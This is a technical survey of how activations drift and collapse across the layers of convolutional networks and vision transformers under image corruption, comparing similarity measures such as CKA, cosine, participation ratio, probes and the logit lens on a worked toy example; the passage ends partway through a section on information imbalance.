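# How Activations Change Across the Layers of Vision Transformers and Convolutional Networks Under Distribution Shift, and What This Reveals About Failure

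## Layers, distribution shift and the meaning of drift

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixels of a picture and scores each class, such as "toucan" or "pelican", on a fixed list. It processes the picture in a sequence of layers. Each layer uses weights learned in training to transform the numbers it receives, then passes the result to the next layer. These intermediate numbers are called activations. The two dominant designs, the convolutional neural network (CNN) and the vision transformer (ViT), both make more mistakes when pictures are noisy, blurred or otherwise unlike the training data. Researchers track activations from layer to layer to find where these mistakes begin and whether they can be detected before the network gives a wrong answer.

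### One image through a convolutional network

A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, which are small grids of weights, often three by three. The layer slides each filter across the image. At every position it multiplies the values under the filter by the weights and adds up the products, so each filter yields a map of where its pattern occurs. The next layer applies its own filters to those maps.

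*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the ResNet, a family of CNNs that is still a standard point of comparison. In the 50-layer version, the first layer applies 64 filters to a color image of 224 × 224 pixels, moving them two pixels at a time, and produces maps of 112 × 112. A pooling step keeps the largest value in each small neighborhood of these maps and halves their width and height to 56 × 56. Over the next four stages, the maps shrink from 56 × 56 to 28 × 28, 14 × 14 and then 7 × 7, while their number grows from 256 to 2,048. Later maps hold less detail about where things are and more about what they are. Finally, global average pooling replaces each map with its mean, and a single linear layer, the classifier, turns the 2,048 means into 1,000 class scores.

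Each stage consists of several blocks, and a block in this network is a group of three convolutional layers with a skip connection around them. If x enters the block and F(x) is what the three layers compute, the output is

y = F(x) + x

A residual block adds its input, x, to the output of its layers through a skip connection, then sets negative values to zero. The block therefore learns a correction to its input instead of a replacement for it. Kaiming He and colleagues used skip connections to reduce errors in deep networks. Without them, their 34-layer network had a higher error rate on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, than their 18-layer network (28.54% against 27.94%). With them, the 34-layer error fell to 25.03%. Where the size of the activations changes between stages, x cannot be added directly, but a learned linear map can resize it first.

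### One image through a vision transformer

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes ViT, a network without convolutions. ViT cuts an image of height H and width W into N = HW/P² square patches of side P, so a 224 × 224 image with 16-pixel patches gives 196 patches. A learned linear map turns each patch into a vector called a patch token, which is 768 numbers long in the ViT-Base model. The network adds a learned position vector to each token, because nothing else in the token records where the patch came from. It also puts a CLS token (short for "class") at the front, a vector that starts out the same for every image and picks up information about the image as it passes through the network.

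ViT-Base then applies twelve blocks. If zₗ stands for all the tokens after block l, each block does two things in turn:

z′ₗ = MSA(LN(zₗ₋₁)) + zₗ₋₁

zₗ = MLP(LN(z′ₗ)) + z′ₗ

LN is layer normalization, which rescales each token. MSA is multi-head self-attention, the only step that moves information between patches. It gives each token a mix of all the tokens' contents, weighted by their relevance to that token, and does this several times in parallel with different learned weights. MLP is the feedforward network, which processes each token separately. It expands the token's 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function and compresses the result back to 768.

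Because of the additions at the end of both lines, attention and the feedforward network never overwrite the tokens. They add to a running sum, the residual stream, which each block reads from and writes to. After the last block, the classifier reads only the normalized CLS token. The patch tokens affect the answer only through what the CLS token has gathered from them by attention, so whatever the last block writes into the patch tokens has no effect on the prediction.

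This design keeps 197 vectors of 768 numbers at every layer instead of using a shrinking grid. A ViT also doesn't have to start with small neighborhoods, as a CNN's filters do. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) found that attention in the lowest layers of large, well-trained ViTs covers both nearby and distant patches.

The word "layer" is ambiguous. A "12-layer" ViT has twelve blocks, and "layer 11" usually means the output of the eleventh. But each block contains several operations, and in *Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026) recorded the activations after eight of them in every block.

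### Two quantities called drift

An image's layer-wise trajectory is the sequence of its activations from the first layer to the last. Sabour, Khasahmadi and Zhao (2026), in *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie*, wrote it as (h₁, …, h_L), where hₗ is the average of the patch tokens after block l and L is the number of blocks. Averaging keeps the trajectory manageable, but other choices are possible. Sabour and colleagues left out the CLS token, whereas Odonnat and colleagues studied it. In a ViT that classifies from the CLS token, only that token's vector reaches the classifier.

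A trajectory can "change" in two ways, and the literature is not careful about keeping them apart.

Layer-to-layer change is the difference hₗ₊₁ − hₗ between a single image's activations at one layer and the next. It occurs in every image, clean or damaged, because each layer transforms the activations it receives. Sabour and colleagues summarized it by dividing the average step length by the straight-line distance from the start of the trajectory to its end. For a network of twelve blocks, a straight path gives 1/12, or about 0.083, and any detour gives a higher value.

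Drift concerns two versions of an image at the same layer. Let x be the clean image and x′ the damaged one. The relative drift that Sabour and colleagues computed at layer l is

δₗ = mean ‖hₗ(x′) − hₗ(x)‖ / mean ‖hₗ(x)‖

with both means taken over many images. The denominator is there because activations can be much larger at some depths than at others, which would make the raw distances hard to compare. A clean image compared with itself has zero drift at every layer, however long its steps are.

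A line of algebra connects the two:

hₗ₊₁(x′) − hₗ₊₁(x) = [hₗ(x′) − hₗ(x)] + [step of x′ − step of x]

The gap at the next layer is the gap at this one plus the difference between the two images' steps. If both images take the same large step, the gap stays as it was. It widens or narrows only where the network treats the two versions differently. (In a ResNet the subtraction inside a step breaks down between stages, where the number of maps changes. Drift has no such trouble, since both versions of the image have the same size at the same layer.)

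Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used "representation drift" in this sense, comparing activations on clean and damaged inputs, for models that read satellite images. One of their measures was centered kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score between two sets of activations. Odonnat and colleagues used "drift" to mean a change in the data itself. Neuroscientists, including Yuan, Serences and Aoi (2026) in *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift*, use "representational drift" for gradual change over time in the brain's response to the same stimulus. That is a separate subject from drift in a classifier whose weights stay fixed.

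### Kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets later. The kind that researchers can control best is artificial corruption. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built the standard test, ImageNet-C, by applying fifteen types of damage to ImageNet's validation images:

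- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each type comes at five severities, which makes 75 conditions. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C apply the same corruptions to much smaller images, with 10 and 100 classes. Hendrycks and Dietterich also supplied one extra corruption per group, including the speckle noise used in several later studies. They asked that nobody train on the benchmark's images, since it is meant to test models on corruptions absent from their training data.

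Trajectory studies use these benchmarks in large part because every corrupted image has a clean original, so drift can be computed for each image.

Severity levels rank the strength of one corruption, but they are not comparable across corruptions. At severity 5 on CIFAR-100-C, the unmodified ViT that Sabour and colleagues tested classified 80.5% of images correctly under snow and 42.0% under Gaussian noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich allowed for this by dividing a model's errors on each corruption by those of AlexNet, an older CNN.

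Drift is harder to measure when the style of the images changes. Odonnat and colleagues tested a ViT on sketches and clipart from the DomainNet collection, and on photographs from other tasks, such as telling flower species apart. A sketch of a dog has no matching clean photograph, so there is no pair from which to compute drift. Researchers must instead compare whole sets of images, or measure how well a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on one layer's frozen activations) classifies them.

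The size of such a shift is also unknown. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) estimates it from the accuracy a model reaches after further training on the new data, and takes lower accuracy to mean a larger shift. Accuracy ranges from 99.15% on the flowers to 89.58% on images with speckle noise. The estimate is rough, because noise that destroys part of the picture would lower accuracy even if the model had seen plenty of noisy images before.

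*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats classes the model never learned and changes in the appearance of familiar ones as separate axes of distribution shift. A driving system encounters a new class when it meets its first bicycle, and a change in appearance when it sees familiar objects at night.

Adversarial changes differ from other shifts because an attacker searches for a tiny alteration, within a fixed size limit, that makes one particular classifier fail. Hendrycks and Dietterich distinguish corruption tests, which measure a classifier's average performance under damage chosen without regard to it, from adversarial tests, which measure its worst-case performance under small changes tailored to it.

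### Two meanings of "out-of-distribution"

The term "out-of-distribution" (OOD) is ambiguous because it can refer to either covariate or semantic shift. Machine-learning researchers call a shift "covariate" when the images change but the link between image and label does not, and "semantic" when the test images come from new classes. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) formally defines both, and under its definition of semantic shift, the training and test sets have no labels in common.

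*COOkeD* (2025) counts only new classes as out-of-distribution (OOD). It treats a blurred photograph of a known class as in-distribution because the classifier should get it right. Odonnat and colleagues judge images by how far they are from the data used in the model's initial training, so they count blurred photographs, sketches and even sharp photographs of flowers as OOD. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) takes a position in between. It holds that a model should cope with mild damage but that its answer should be discarded if the damage is bad enough, with no agreed boundary between the two.

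It is hard to see where a general boundary would come from. Lehmann and colleagues added synthetic clouds to satellite images, covering about 20% of the pixels at severity 1 and all of them at severity 5. Average accuracy across their 16 models fell from 0.84 on clean images to 0.15. They counted the clouds as covariate shift only to the extent that the label remains recoverable. Under full cloud it may not be, in which case abstaining is better than predicting any class.

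These definitions imply opposite requirements for a layer. If a layer removes noise so well that an image of a dog and its noisy copy produce identical activations, those activations are ideal for classifying the dog but useless for detecting the noise. If a layer keeps only what separates its training classes, which include cars and motorcycles, a bicycle may produce activations like a motorcycle's, with nothing at that layer to mark it as new. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that coping with changed images and detecting unfamiliar ones are different goals that can conflict. Low drift helps with the first goal but hinders a detector meant to flag damaged images. A claim that some layer is "best for OOD data" therefore means little unless it specifies the kind of data and the task.

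### Three meanings of late-layer collapse

"Collapse" is at least as ambiguous as "drift". *Mint* (Bao, Deng and He, 2025) reports "variance collapse" in CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. As corruption grows more severe, CLIP's image embeddings (the vectors it produces for whole images) draw closer together, both within classes and between them. *HOLE* (2025) reports that in layer 11 of a ViT, the strongest Gaussian noise broke the activations of CIFAR-10 images into 128 clusters, up from 33 on clean images. Most clusters still held a single class, so the classes had split rather than merged. Both results can be right, since the models and measures differ, but "collapse" does not accurately describe both.

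Late-layer collapse can mean at least three things. In neural collapse, the activations of all images in a class converge towards one point in the last layers of a trained classifier. In oversmoothing, the patch tokens of a single image become more alike as they pass through a deep ViT. In dimensional collapse under corruption, the sense Lehmann and colleagues use, the activations of a set of corrupted images vary along fewer directions than those of the clean originals.

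## How change across layers is measured

Whether a layer has drifted or collapsed depends on what one computes from its activations, and the common measures can disagree about the same images. A toy example makes the disagreements easy to check by hand. Suppose a layer produces only two numbers per image, and four clean images have these activations:

(2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1), (−2, −1)

The sign of the second number gives the class. The first number varies more but is unrelated to the class, and might track the brightness of the background.

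Now suppose one of two shifts acts on these images. Shift A rotates every activation by 90 degrees, so (2, 1) becomes (−1, 2) and (2, −1) becomes (1, 2). Shift B sets the second number to zero, so (2, 1) and (2, −1) both become (2, 0). Shift A loses no information even though it moves the activations much farther than shift B, which erases the information that separates the classes.

### Fixed readouts and retrained probes

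A linear probe tests directly whether the class can be read from a layer. For an activation z, it computes

p = softmax(Wz + b)

where W and b are learned weights and softmax turns the class scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

On shifted images, the result depends on which activations the researcher used to fit the probe. A fixed readout keeps the weights it learned from clean images, while a retrained probe learns new weights from shifted images and their labels. In the example, the fixed readout is the rule "take the sign of the second number". Under Shift A, the class is instead encoded in the first number, with its sign reversed. The fixed readout gets two of the four images right, which is chance, and a retrained probe scores 100%. Under Shift B, both score 50% because images of opposite classes have identical activations, so no probe can tell them apart.

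The classifier at the end of a deployed network is a fixed readout, so Shift A would hurt it as much as Shift B. Refitting the classifier fully repairs the damage from Shift A's rotation, but it cannot recover a class that an earlier layer has erased under Shift B.

The same ambiguity affects individual features. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) tracked features with sparse autoencoders, small networks that describe each activation as a combination of a few learned features. When they applied one layer's autoencoder to another layer, a low match score could mean either that the feature had disappeared or that the other layer represented it in a rotated or split form. They therefore trained a second autoencoder on the other layer and kept the higher of the two match scores.

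Retrained probes can mislead too. Suppose the class depended on whether the two numbers had the same sign. The clean activations would still determine the class completely, yet no straight line could put more than three of the four images on the correct side. A layer with a low linear score may therefore still encode the class in a form that a linear probe cannot recover. A probe with 768 inputs can also fit almost any two-way labeling of 500 images, so researchers have to score it on images not used to fit it. Even then, a high score shows that the class is recoverable, not that later layers use it. Probes also need labels, and Järve and colleagues point out that this limits them to attributes that someone has already annotated.

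### Cosine similarity and relative drift

Two measures follow each image from its clean activation x to its shifted activation x′. Per-image cosine similarity compares their directions:

mean cosine = (1/N) Σ (xᵢ · xᵢ′) / (‖xᵢ‖ ‖xᵢ′‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two activations point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It is 0 for every image under Shift A and 4/(2√5), or about 0.89, under Shift B.

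Cosine similarity does not depend on vector length, so it would stay at 1 if a shift doubled every activation. Relative drift, which divides the distance moved by the norm of the clean activation, would be 1.00. That value suggests a serious change, even though the sign of the second number in the activation vector would still give the right class for every image.

In the example, all clean activations have length √5. Shift A moves each of them by √10, a relative drift of 1.41, and Shift B moves each by 1, a relative drift of 0.45. Shift B looks harmless by this measure, even though it is the shift that erases the class.

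Both measures also depend on where zero is. Adding 10 to the first number of every activation, clean and shifted, changes nothing about the classes or the damage. But it lowers the relative drift of Shift B from 0.45 to 0.10, because the clean norms are now much larger, and raises its cosine from 0.89 to 0.99. A large component common to all images can hide drift in this way. Subtracting the average activation first removes this problem for the cosine. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), a study of language models, uses a centered cosine of this kind.

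### Centered kernel alignment

CKA compares whole sets of activations instead of following single images. Let X be a table with one row per image and one column per number in the activation, and let Y be the same table for another condition or another layer. After subtracting each column's mean, linear CKA is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. An equivalent way to compute it is to list how similar every image is to every other image in X, do the same for Y, and take the cosine between the two lists. X and Y need the same images but not the same number of columns. CKA can therefore compare two stages of a ResNet, where subtracting one activation from the other is impossible. Applied to successive layers it measures layer-to-layer change, and applied to clean and shifted images at one layer it measures drift.

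A rotation doesn't change any of the similarities between images, so Shift A gives a CKA of exactly 1.00, even though the per-image cosine is 0. For Shift B, XᵀX has 16 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while YᵀY and YᵀX both have 16 and 0 on theirs. CKA is therefore 256/(√272 × 16), or 0.97. Lehmann and colleagues use a formula corrected for small-sample bias, which also gives 0.97 here.

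CKA barely falls when the class is lost because its formula squares the variances. The class coordinate holds 20% of the variance in the clean activations but only 6% of the sum of squared variances. If the first number were ±10 instead of ±2, CKA would stay above 0.9999 under Shift B, even though the shift would still erase the class.

Irrelevant variation can lower CKA even when the class information is intact. For example, each activation could have a third number that is 0 for clean images and that a shift changes to 10, −10, −10 and 10 for the four images in order. CKA then drops to 0.04, although a fixed readout of the second number still classifies every image correctly. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives the general result that, with strong enough noise, CKA between otherwise identical activations is at most of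 the order of √(k/P), where k is the number of signal dimensions and P the number of inputs.

### How far to trust a similarity score

In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021), Ding, Denain and Steinhardt checked similarity measures against what networks could do. In a test resembling Shift B, they took the last layer of BERT, a language model, and deleted its principal components, the directions of variation, starting with those that carried the least variance. They had to delete 97% of the components before the CKA distance from the original layer exceeded the distance between two networks trained from different random starting points. By then, the accuracy of a probe for sentiment had fallen from 80% to 63%, with chance at 50%.

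An older measure, orthogonal Procrustes distance, crossed its own threshold at about 85%, when the probe was at 70%. It rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible and measures what is left. For two sets A and B, centered and scaled to norm 1, it is

d(A, B) = ‖A‖² + ‖B‖² − 2‖AᵀB‖*

where A and B have one row per image and ‖·‖* is the sum of the singular values. In the toy example it is 0 for Shift A and 0.21 for Shift B on a scale from 0 to 2. That is about a tenth of its range, compared with 3% for CKA.

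Ding and colleagues also asked whether similarity could predict accuracy on out-of-distribution data. They took the most accurate network in a collection as the reference and checked whether networks with activations further from the reference's also had a larger gap in accuracy. This was sometimes true, as with 100 BERT models that differed only in the random seed of their fine-tuning. Their accuracy on part of HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts, ranged from 0 to nearly 60%, and the rank correlation between distance and accuracy gap was 0.46 for CKA and 0.55 for Procrustes. Both distances were computed from activations on ordinary sentences, so they reflected differences in out-of-distribution behavior without using any out-of-distribution data.

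The result did not hold for models that also differed in their initial training. On a challenge set about numerical reasoning, the average correlations were between 0.03 and 0.12, and no measure did better than chance. For 100 small ResNets tested on CIFAR-10-C, the average correlations were 0.04 for CKA and 0.06 for Procrustes. Ding and colleagues suggest that these models may have differed too little in accuracy to leave much to predict.

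These experiments compared different networks on the same ordinary data, whereas drift is the difference between one network's activations on two versions of the data. The poor results on CIFAR-10-C therefore don't rule out a link between drift and error, and Sabour and colleagues did find that the two were correlated across corruptions. But those results are a good reason to check any similarity score against accuracy before using it as a substitute for it.

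Järve and colleagues (2026) stress that CKA does not show whether two layers encode the same features, since their activations can be similar overall even when the features differ. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) warns that a high CKA between successive layers does not prove that the later one does nothing, because a layer can transform its input and still preserve the arrangement of the images. For example, a layer that performed Shift A would have a CKA of 1.00 with the layer before it.

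High CKA values may also be too common to be informative. In *Simplifying Neural Networks During Training*, Sciandra, Fonio and Esposito (2026) computed CKA between successive layers of several kinds of network to look for the point where feature extraction gives way to classification. The lowest values fell near the transition they had located by other means in ResNets, but often did not in VGG networks (an older family of CNNs) or plain fully connected networks. The paper describes the values as "often uniformly high", which leaves little contrast between layers.

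A CKA value is also hard to interpret on its own. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that duplicating or rescaling features changes it. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) shows that it can depend on whether one samples many inputs or many neurons first, and favors a related distance that can be interpreted as the average difference between signals decoded linearly from the two sets of activations.

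### Participation ratio and numerical rank

Dimensional collapse needs a different kind of measure, one that counts the directions in which activations vary. Let λ₁, λ₂ and so on be the variances along the principal components. The participation ratio is

PR = (Σλₖ)² / Σλₖ²

The ratio is n when n directions share the variance equally, and 1 when one direction holds all of it. The clean activations in the example have variances in the proportion 16 to 4, so their ratio is 400/272, or 1.47. Rotation doesn't change the ratio, and Shift B lowers it to 1.

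Numerical rank is the number of directions whose variance exceeds a small fraction of the largest variance. Sciandra and colleagues set this fraction at one thousandth. All directions above the threshold count equally, however weak they are. The clean activations and those under Shift A have rank 2, while those under Shift B have rank 1. Sciandra and colleagues decided not to use numerical rank in their own method, partly because it takes a lot of computation during training and partly because it showed no consistent pattern across architectures.

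Either count can fall while the class remains perfectly readable. Suppose a shift shrinks the second number from ±1 to ±0.1. The participation ratio drops to about 1.005, almost as low as under Shift B, but the sign of the second number still gives every class. At ±0.05 the numerical rank also falls to 1, and the fixed readout is still right every time. (Real activations are noisy, and a signal this weak would be easier to drown out.)

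A dimension count can also stay the same when the activations lose their information about the class. If a shift replaced the second number with a coin flip between 1 and −1, the participation ratio over many images would remain at 1.47, but no probe could predict the class better than chance. Labels are needed to test whether the variation is related to the class, because the count only measures how widely the activations vary.

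### Drift and lost information

| Measure | No shift | Shift A: rotation | Shift B: class erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Mean per-image cosine | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.89 |
| Relative drift | 0.00 | 1.41 | 0.45 |
| Participation ratio | 1.47 | 1.47 | 1.00 |
| Numerical rank | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Fixed readout | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Retrained probe | 100% | 100% | 50% |

How far activations drift is different from how much information they lose. The rotation looks worse than the other shift on both cosine similarity and relative drift, even though it destroys no information. Both shifts look nearly harmless on CKA. The fixed readout cannot distinguish the two shifts, and only the retrained probe measures what information about the class remains in the layer.

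Lehmann and colleagues found something similar in real models when they compared models trained on satellite images with models trained on everyday photographs. Average CKA between clean and corrupted activations in the final layer fell from 0.93 under the mildest corruption to 0.71 under the strongest for the satellite models, and from 0.83 to 0.40 for the photograph models. The satellite models' activations seemed far more stable, yet these models were slightly less accurate under corruption.

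One possible reason is that the satellite models' clean activations had a participation ratio of about 13, compared with 31 for the others. When a few directions account for most of the variance, CKA stays high as long as those directions are preserved, even if the others change.

Lehmann and colleagues conclude that the satellite models lose just as much task information as the others, but their evidence does not establish this, because they fitted their probes on clean images and applied them to corrupted ones without retraining. Accuracy could drop because information was lost, as in Shift B, or because it moved, as in Shift A. The probes would need to be retrained on the corrupted images to tell these apart.

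### The magnitude and angle of a trajectory

The measures so far describe one layer at a time or compare two. Sabour and colleagues also summarize a single image's whole trajectory, from the input embedding h₀ to the last block's output h_L, with two numbers:

Mag = [(1/L) Σ ‖hₗ₊₁ − hₗ‖] / ‖h_L − h₀‖

Ang = [(1/L) Σ ∠(hₗ₊₁, hₗ)] / ∠(h_L, h₀)

The sums run from l = 0 to L − 1, and ∠ is the angle between two activations. Magnitude is the ratio of step length to end-to-end distance introduced earlier, and angle is its counterpart for changes of direction. Unlike drift, both can be computed for a damaged image without a clean copy.

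Suppose the first image in the example reaches (2, 1) in two equal steps along a straight path, from (0, 1) through (1, 1). The magnitude and the angle score are both 0.50. If Shift B affects only the last layer, the path ends at (2, 0), the magnitude rises slightly to 0.54, and the angle score stays at 0.50. If Shift A affects only the last layer instead, the path ends at (−1, 2), and the scores rise to 1.14 and 2.19. Shift A, which preserves the class, again produces the larger response.

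If Shift A acts on every layer, neither score changes, because rotating an entire path preserves its lengths and angles. Relative drift, however, would be 1.41 at each layer. The scores can flag an unusual path, but a normal score does not guarantee that the activations are in the region a later classifier was trained on. The scores also cannot show where a disturbance occurs, since each reduces all the layers to a single number.

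### The logit lens

A logit is a class score before softmax. The logit lens applies the network's final classifier to an earlier layer, as though the network had stopped there. The method comes from language models, where *LLM Microscope* (2025) credits it to a 2020 post by the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) adapts it to ViTs by feeding the classifier the CLS token from an intermediate block. For a ViT whose classifier expects a normalized token, the calculation is

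logitsₗ = W · LN(cₗ) + b

where cₗ is the CLS token after block l, LN is the final layer normalization, and W and b are the final classifier's own weights. The output is a class prediction at every depth, from which one can find the first block where the correct class comes out on top. No training is necessary. It works because the residual stream has the same width throughout a ViT. In a ResNet the number of maps changes between stages, so the final classifier does not even fit the earlier ones.

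The logit lens applies the same fixed readout to every layer, so it has the same weakness as a fixed readout applied across datasets. Suppose the last layer holds the four clean activations of the example and an earlier layer holds them rotated by 90 degrees. The lens would score 50% at the earlier layer, while a probe trained on that layer would score 100%. A lens score that rises with depth can therefore mean either that the network is still computing the class, or that earlier layers already encode it and later layers are moving it into the directions the classifier uses.

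One remedy is the tuned lens. *LLM Microscope* describes it as a small linear map with an offset, trained for each layer so that the final classifier's output from that layer matches the model's eventual output as closely as possible. This corrects for differences between layers. However, a map trained on clean images stays fixed when it is applied to corrupted ones, so a low score on those images remains ambiguous.

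*PatchLens* (2026) lists two further limits, again for language models. The top prediction at one layer may be overwritten later, and information the model later uses may never appear among its top predictions. A correct prediction in the lens at an early layer is therefore weak evidence that the network identified the class and then lost that information.

### CLS token or average of the patches

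Every measure in this section requires one vector per image, so researchers must choose how to reduce a ViT's tokens or a CNN's feature maps to that vector. The choice can change the result.

Averaging patch tokens cancels changes that point in opposite directions. Suppose an image has two patch tokens, (2, 3) and (2, −1), with an average of (2, 1). If a corruption moves them to (2, 6) and (2, −4), each token has moved by 3, but the average is still (2, 1), so the measured drift is zero. If a corruption instead moves all tokens by the same amount in the same direction, the average moves by that amount too. A difference in drift between two corruptions may therefore reflect how uniformly they affect the image as well as how strongly.

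The CLS token can behave differently again, because it draws on some patches more than others. Damage to a few patches it draws on heavily may change it a lot, while damage to patches it barely uses may have little effect. Järve and colleagues use the CLS token, whereas Sabour and colleagues average the patches, so even the same measure would describe different parts of the network in the two studies.

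An experiment by Sciandra and colleagues shows how much pooling can affect accuracy in a CNN. They cut a ten-layer ResNet short, attached a new classifier and trained the shortened network on CIFAR-100. With the cut after layer 2, a classifier that received every value in the maps reached 24% accuracy, while one that received only the average of each map reached 45% with about an eightieth of the parameters. Averaging across the maps at each position, which keeps location but discards which pattern was detected, gave 16%. After layer 5, the first two methods reached 61% and 60%, and the third reached 38%. The shortened networks kept training, so these are not probe scores for frozen activations. But the apparent gain from layer 2 to layer 5 is 36 percentage points with all the values and 15 with averages, so a curve of accuracy against depth partly reflects the pooling method.

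## What the layers of CNNs and vision transformers do on ordinary images

An abrupt change between layers on a corrupted image is a sign of damage only if clean images don't produce it too. The normal pattern differs between CNNs and ViTs, and within a ViT between the CLS token and the patch tokens.

### Stages in ResNets, uniform layers in ViTs

In 2021, Raghu and colleagues used CKA to measure the similarity between pairs of layers in ResNets and ViTs of several sizes. Most of these models were trained on JFT-300M, a Google dataset of about 300 million labeled images. The ResNet layers fell into distinct stages, with much lower similarity between early and late layers than within a stage. The ViT layers were more alike throughout, and even the lowest were quite similar to the highest.

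The two designs also progress at different rates. The lower half of a 50-layer ResNet matched roughly the lowest quarter of a large ViT's layers, and the upper half matched about the next third. The ViT's remaining layers did not closely match any of the ResNet's layers.

One reason is that vision transformers combine distant parts of the image in earlier layers than CNNs do. Raghu and colleagues measured the average distance in pixels between a patch and the patches it draws on, weighted by attention, for every attention head (one of the parallel attention operations in a block). The lowest blocks had both local heads and heads that spanned the whole image, while in the highest blocks every head spanned it. In a CNN, the region that influences each activation grows only gradually with each layer.

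To test whether the wider view changes the activations, the researchers grouped the first block's attention heads by attention distance and compared each group's output with early ResNet layers. The similarity fell steadily as the distance grew.

These patterns are partly learned. The two largest ViTs did not develop local heads in their lowest blocks when trained only on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million images, and their accuracy was much lower. The smaller ViT-B/32 developed local heads with either dataset. A difference between one ViT and one CNN may therefore come from the amount of training data as well as the architecture.

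### The part played by skip connections

Raghu and colleagues also measured how much of each operation's result comes through the skip connection. If z is the vector that the skip connection carries and f(z) is what attention or the feedforward network adds to it, the ratio is

‖z‖ / ‖f(z)‖

When the ratio is high, the operation changes the vector only slightly. At a ratio of 10, for instance, one addition can turn it by at most about six degrees. The ratios were much higher in a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet than in a ResNet-50.

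In the first half of the ViT, the blocks substantially rewrote the patch tokens, while the skip connections carried the CLS token through almost unchanged. In the second half, the blocks changed the CLS token a lot and the patch tokens little.

Raghu and colleagues then trained ViTs that lacked skip connections in one chosen block. Layers before that block were very dissimilar to layers after it, and removing the connections from a middle block lowered performance by 4%. The uniform pattern broke exactly where the researchers intervened, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. But skip connections alone can't explain the contrast with ResNets, which have them too. In a ResNet, they contribute a smaller share of each block's output, and the feature maps change size between stages.

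Skip connections also seem to keep a ViT's activations from rotating between layers. In *Tracing Representation Progression*, Jiang, Zhou and Zhu (2024) trained DeiT-S, a small twelve-block ViT, from scratch on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet. For each image, they computed the centered cosine similarity between its CLS tokens at different layers. Unlike CKA, this measure changes when activations rotate, yet the two followed the same trend. This makes the logit lens more reasonable for such a model, since activations in earlier layers already lie along roughly the same directions that the final classifier uses.

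The cosine was higher for layers closer together and almost zero for distant layers. This fits the large changes in the CLS token in late layers. The claim that ViT layers are alike does not hold for every token. On CIFAR-10 the activations changed quickly at first and then leveled off, but on ImageNet they kept changing through the whole network. Jiang and colleagues found similar patterns in CLIP. They did not run the comparison on CNNs, whose layers differ in size.

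### Late blocks rewrite the CLS token

Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021) found a similar pattern in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* by correlating the activations after each block with those after every other block. Their main example was the 24-block ViT-L/16, in versions trained on two datasets. When all tokens were included, the later blocks formed one large, highly correlated group, but the CLS token changed slowly at first and rapidly in the later blocks.

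They describe the ViT's blocks as falling into groups "much like ResNets". This differs mostly in emphasis from Raghu and colleagues' description of ViTs as uniform. Raghu and colleagues mean uniform in comparison with ResNets, and their own ratios show the ViT's behavior changing about halfway through.

Bhojanapalli and colleagues also tested whether patch tokens in the late layers still need to exchange information. In a ViT-B/16 trained on JFT-300M, they removed attention between patches, leaving only attention between patches and the CLS token. Doing this in the last blocks had relatively little effect on accuracy, but doing it in the first blocks seriously reduced it.

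The late blocks are still useful. The researchers could delete almost any single block after the first with little loss of accuracy, but accuracy fell steadily as they deleted more. Deletions reduced accuracy more in models trained on more data. On CIFAR-10, where Jiang and colleagues saw the activations level off, the final classifier's accuracy on the training images kept rising up to the last block.

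For a study of drift, this means that the choice of token affects where a problem seems to begin. If the late patch tokens take only small steps on both the clean and the corrupted image, most of the gap between them must come from earlier blocks. The CLS token has much more room to diverge late. (Small steps do not imply that an image's patch tokens resemble one another, which is the separate question of token similarity.)

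### Smooth steps in transformers, erratic steps in ConvNeXt

ResNets are an old point of comparison. Mahaut and Baroni (2026), in *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, studied four larger models:

| Model | Design | Training objective | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | transformer | classify images | 304 million |
| ConvNeXt | CNN | classify images | 350 million |
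| DINOv2 | transformer | self-supervised learning with distillation | 1,136 million |
| iGPT | transformer | predict the next pixel | 1,362 million |

Self-supervised models learn from images without class labels, and distillation trains one network to reproduce another's outputs.

Their measure, information imbalance, asks whether images that are neighbors in one layer are still neighbors in another. For layers A and B and N images, it is

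Δ(A → B) ≈ (2/N) ⟨rᴮ | rᴬ = 1⟩

To compute it, one finds each image's nearest neighbor in A, ranks that neighbor by distance in B, and averages the ranks. With 10,000 images, a value of 0.2 means that the nearest neighbor in A is on average about the 1,000th nearest in B. The value is close to 0 if the nearest neighbors stay the same and close to 1 if their order in B is random. Unlike CKA, it depends on direction, because A may predict the neighbors in B better than B predicts those in A.

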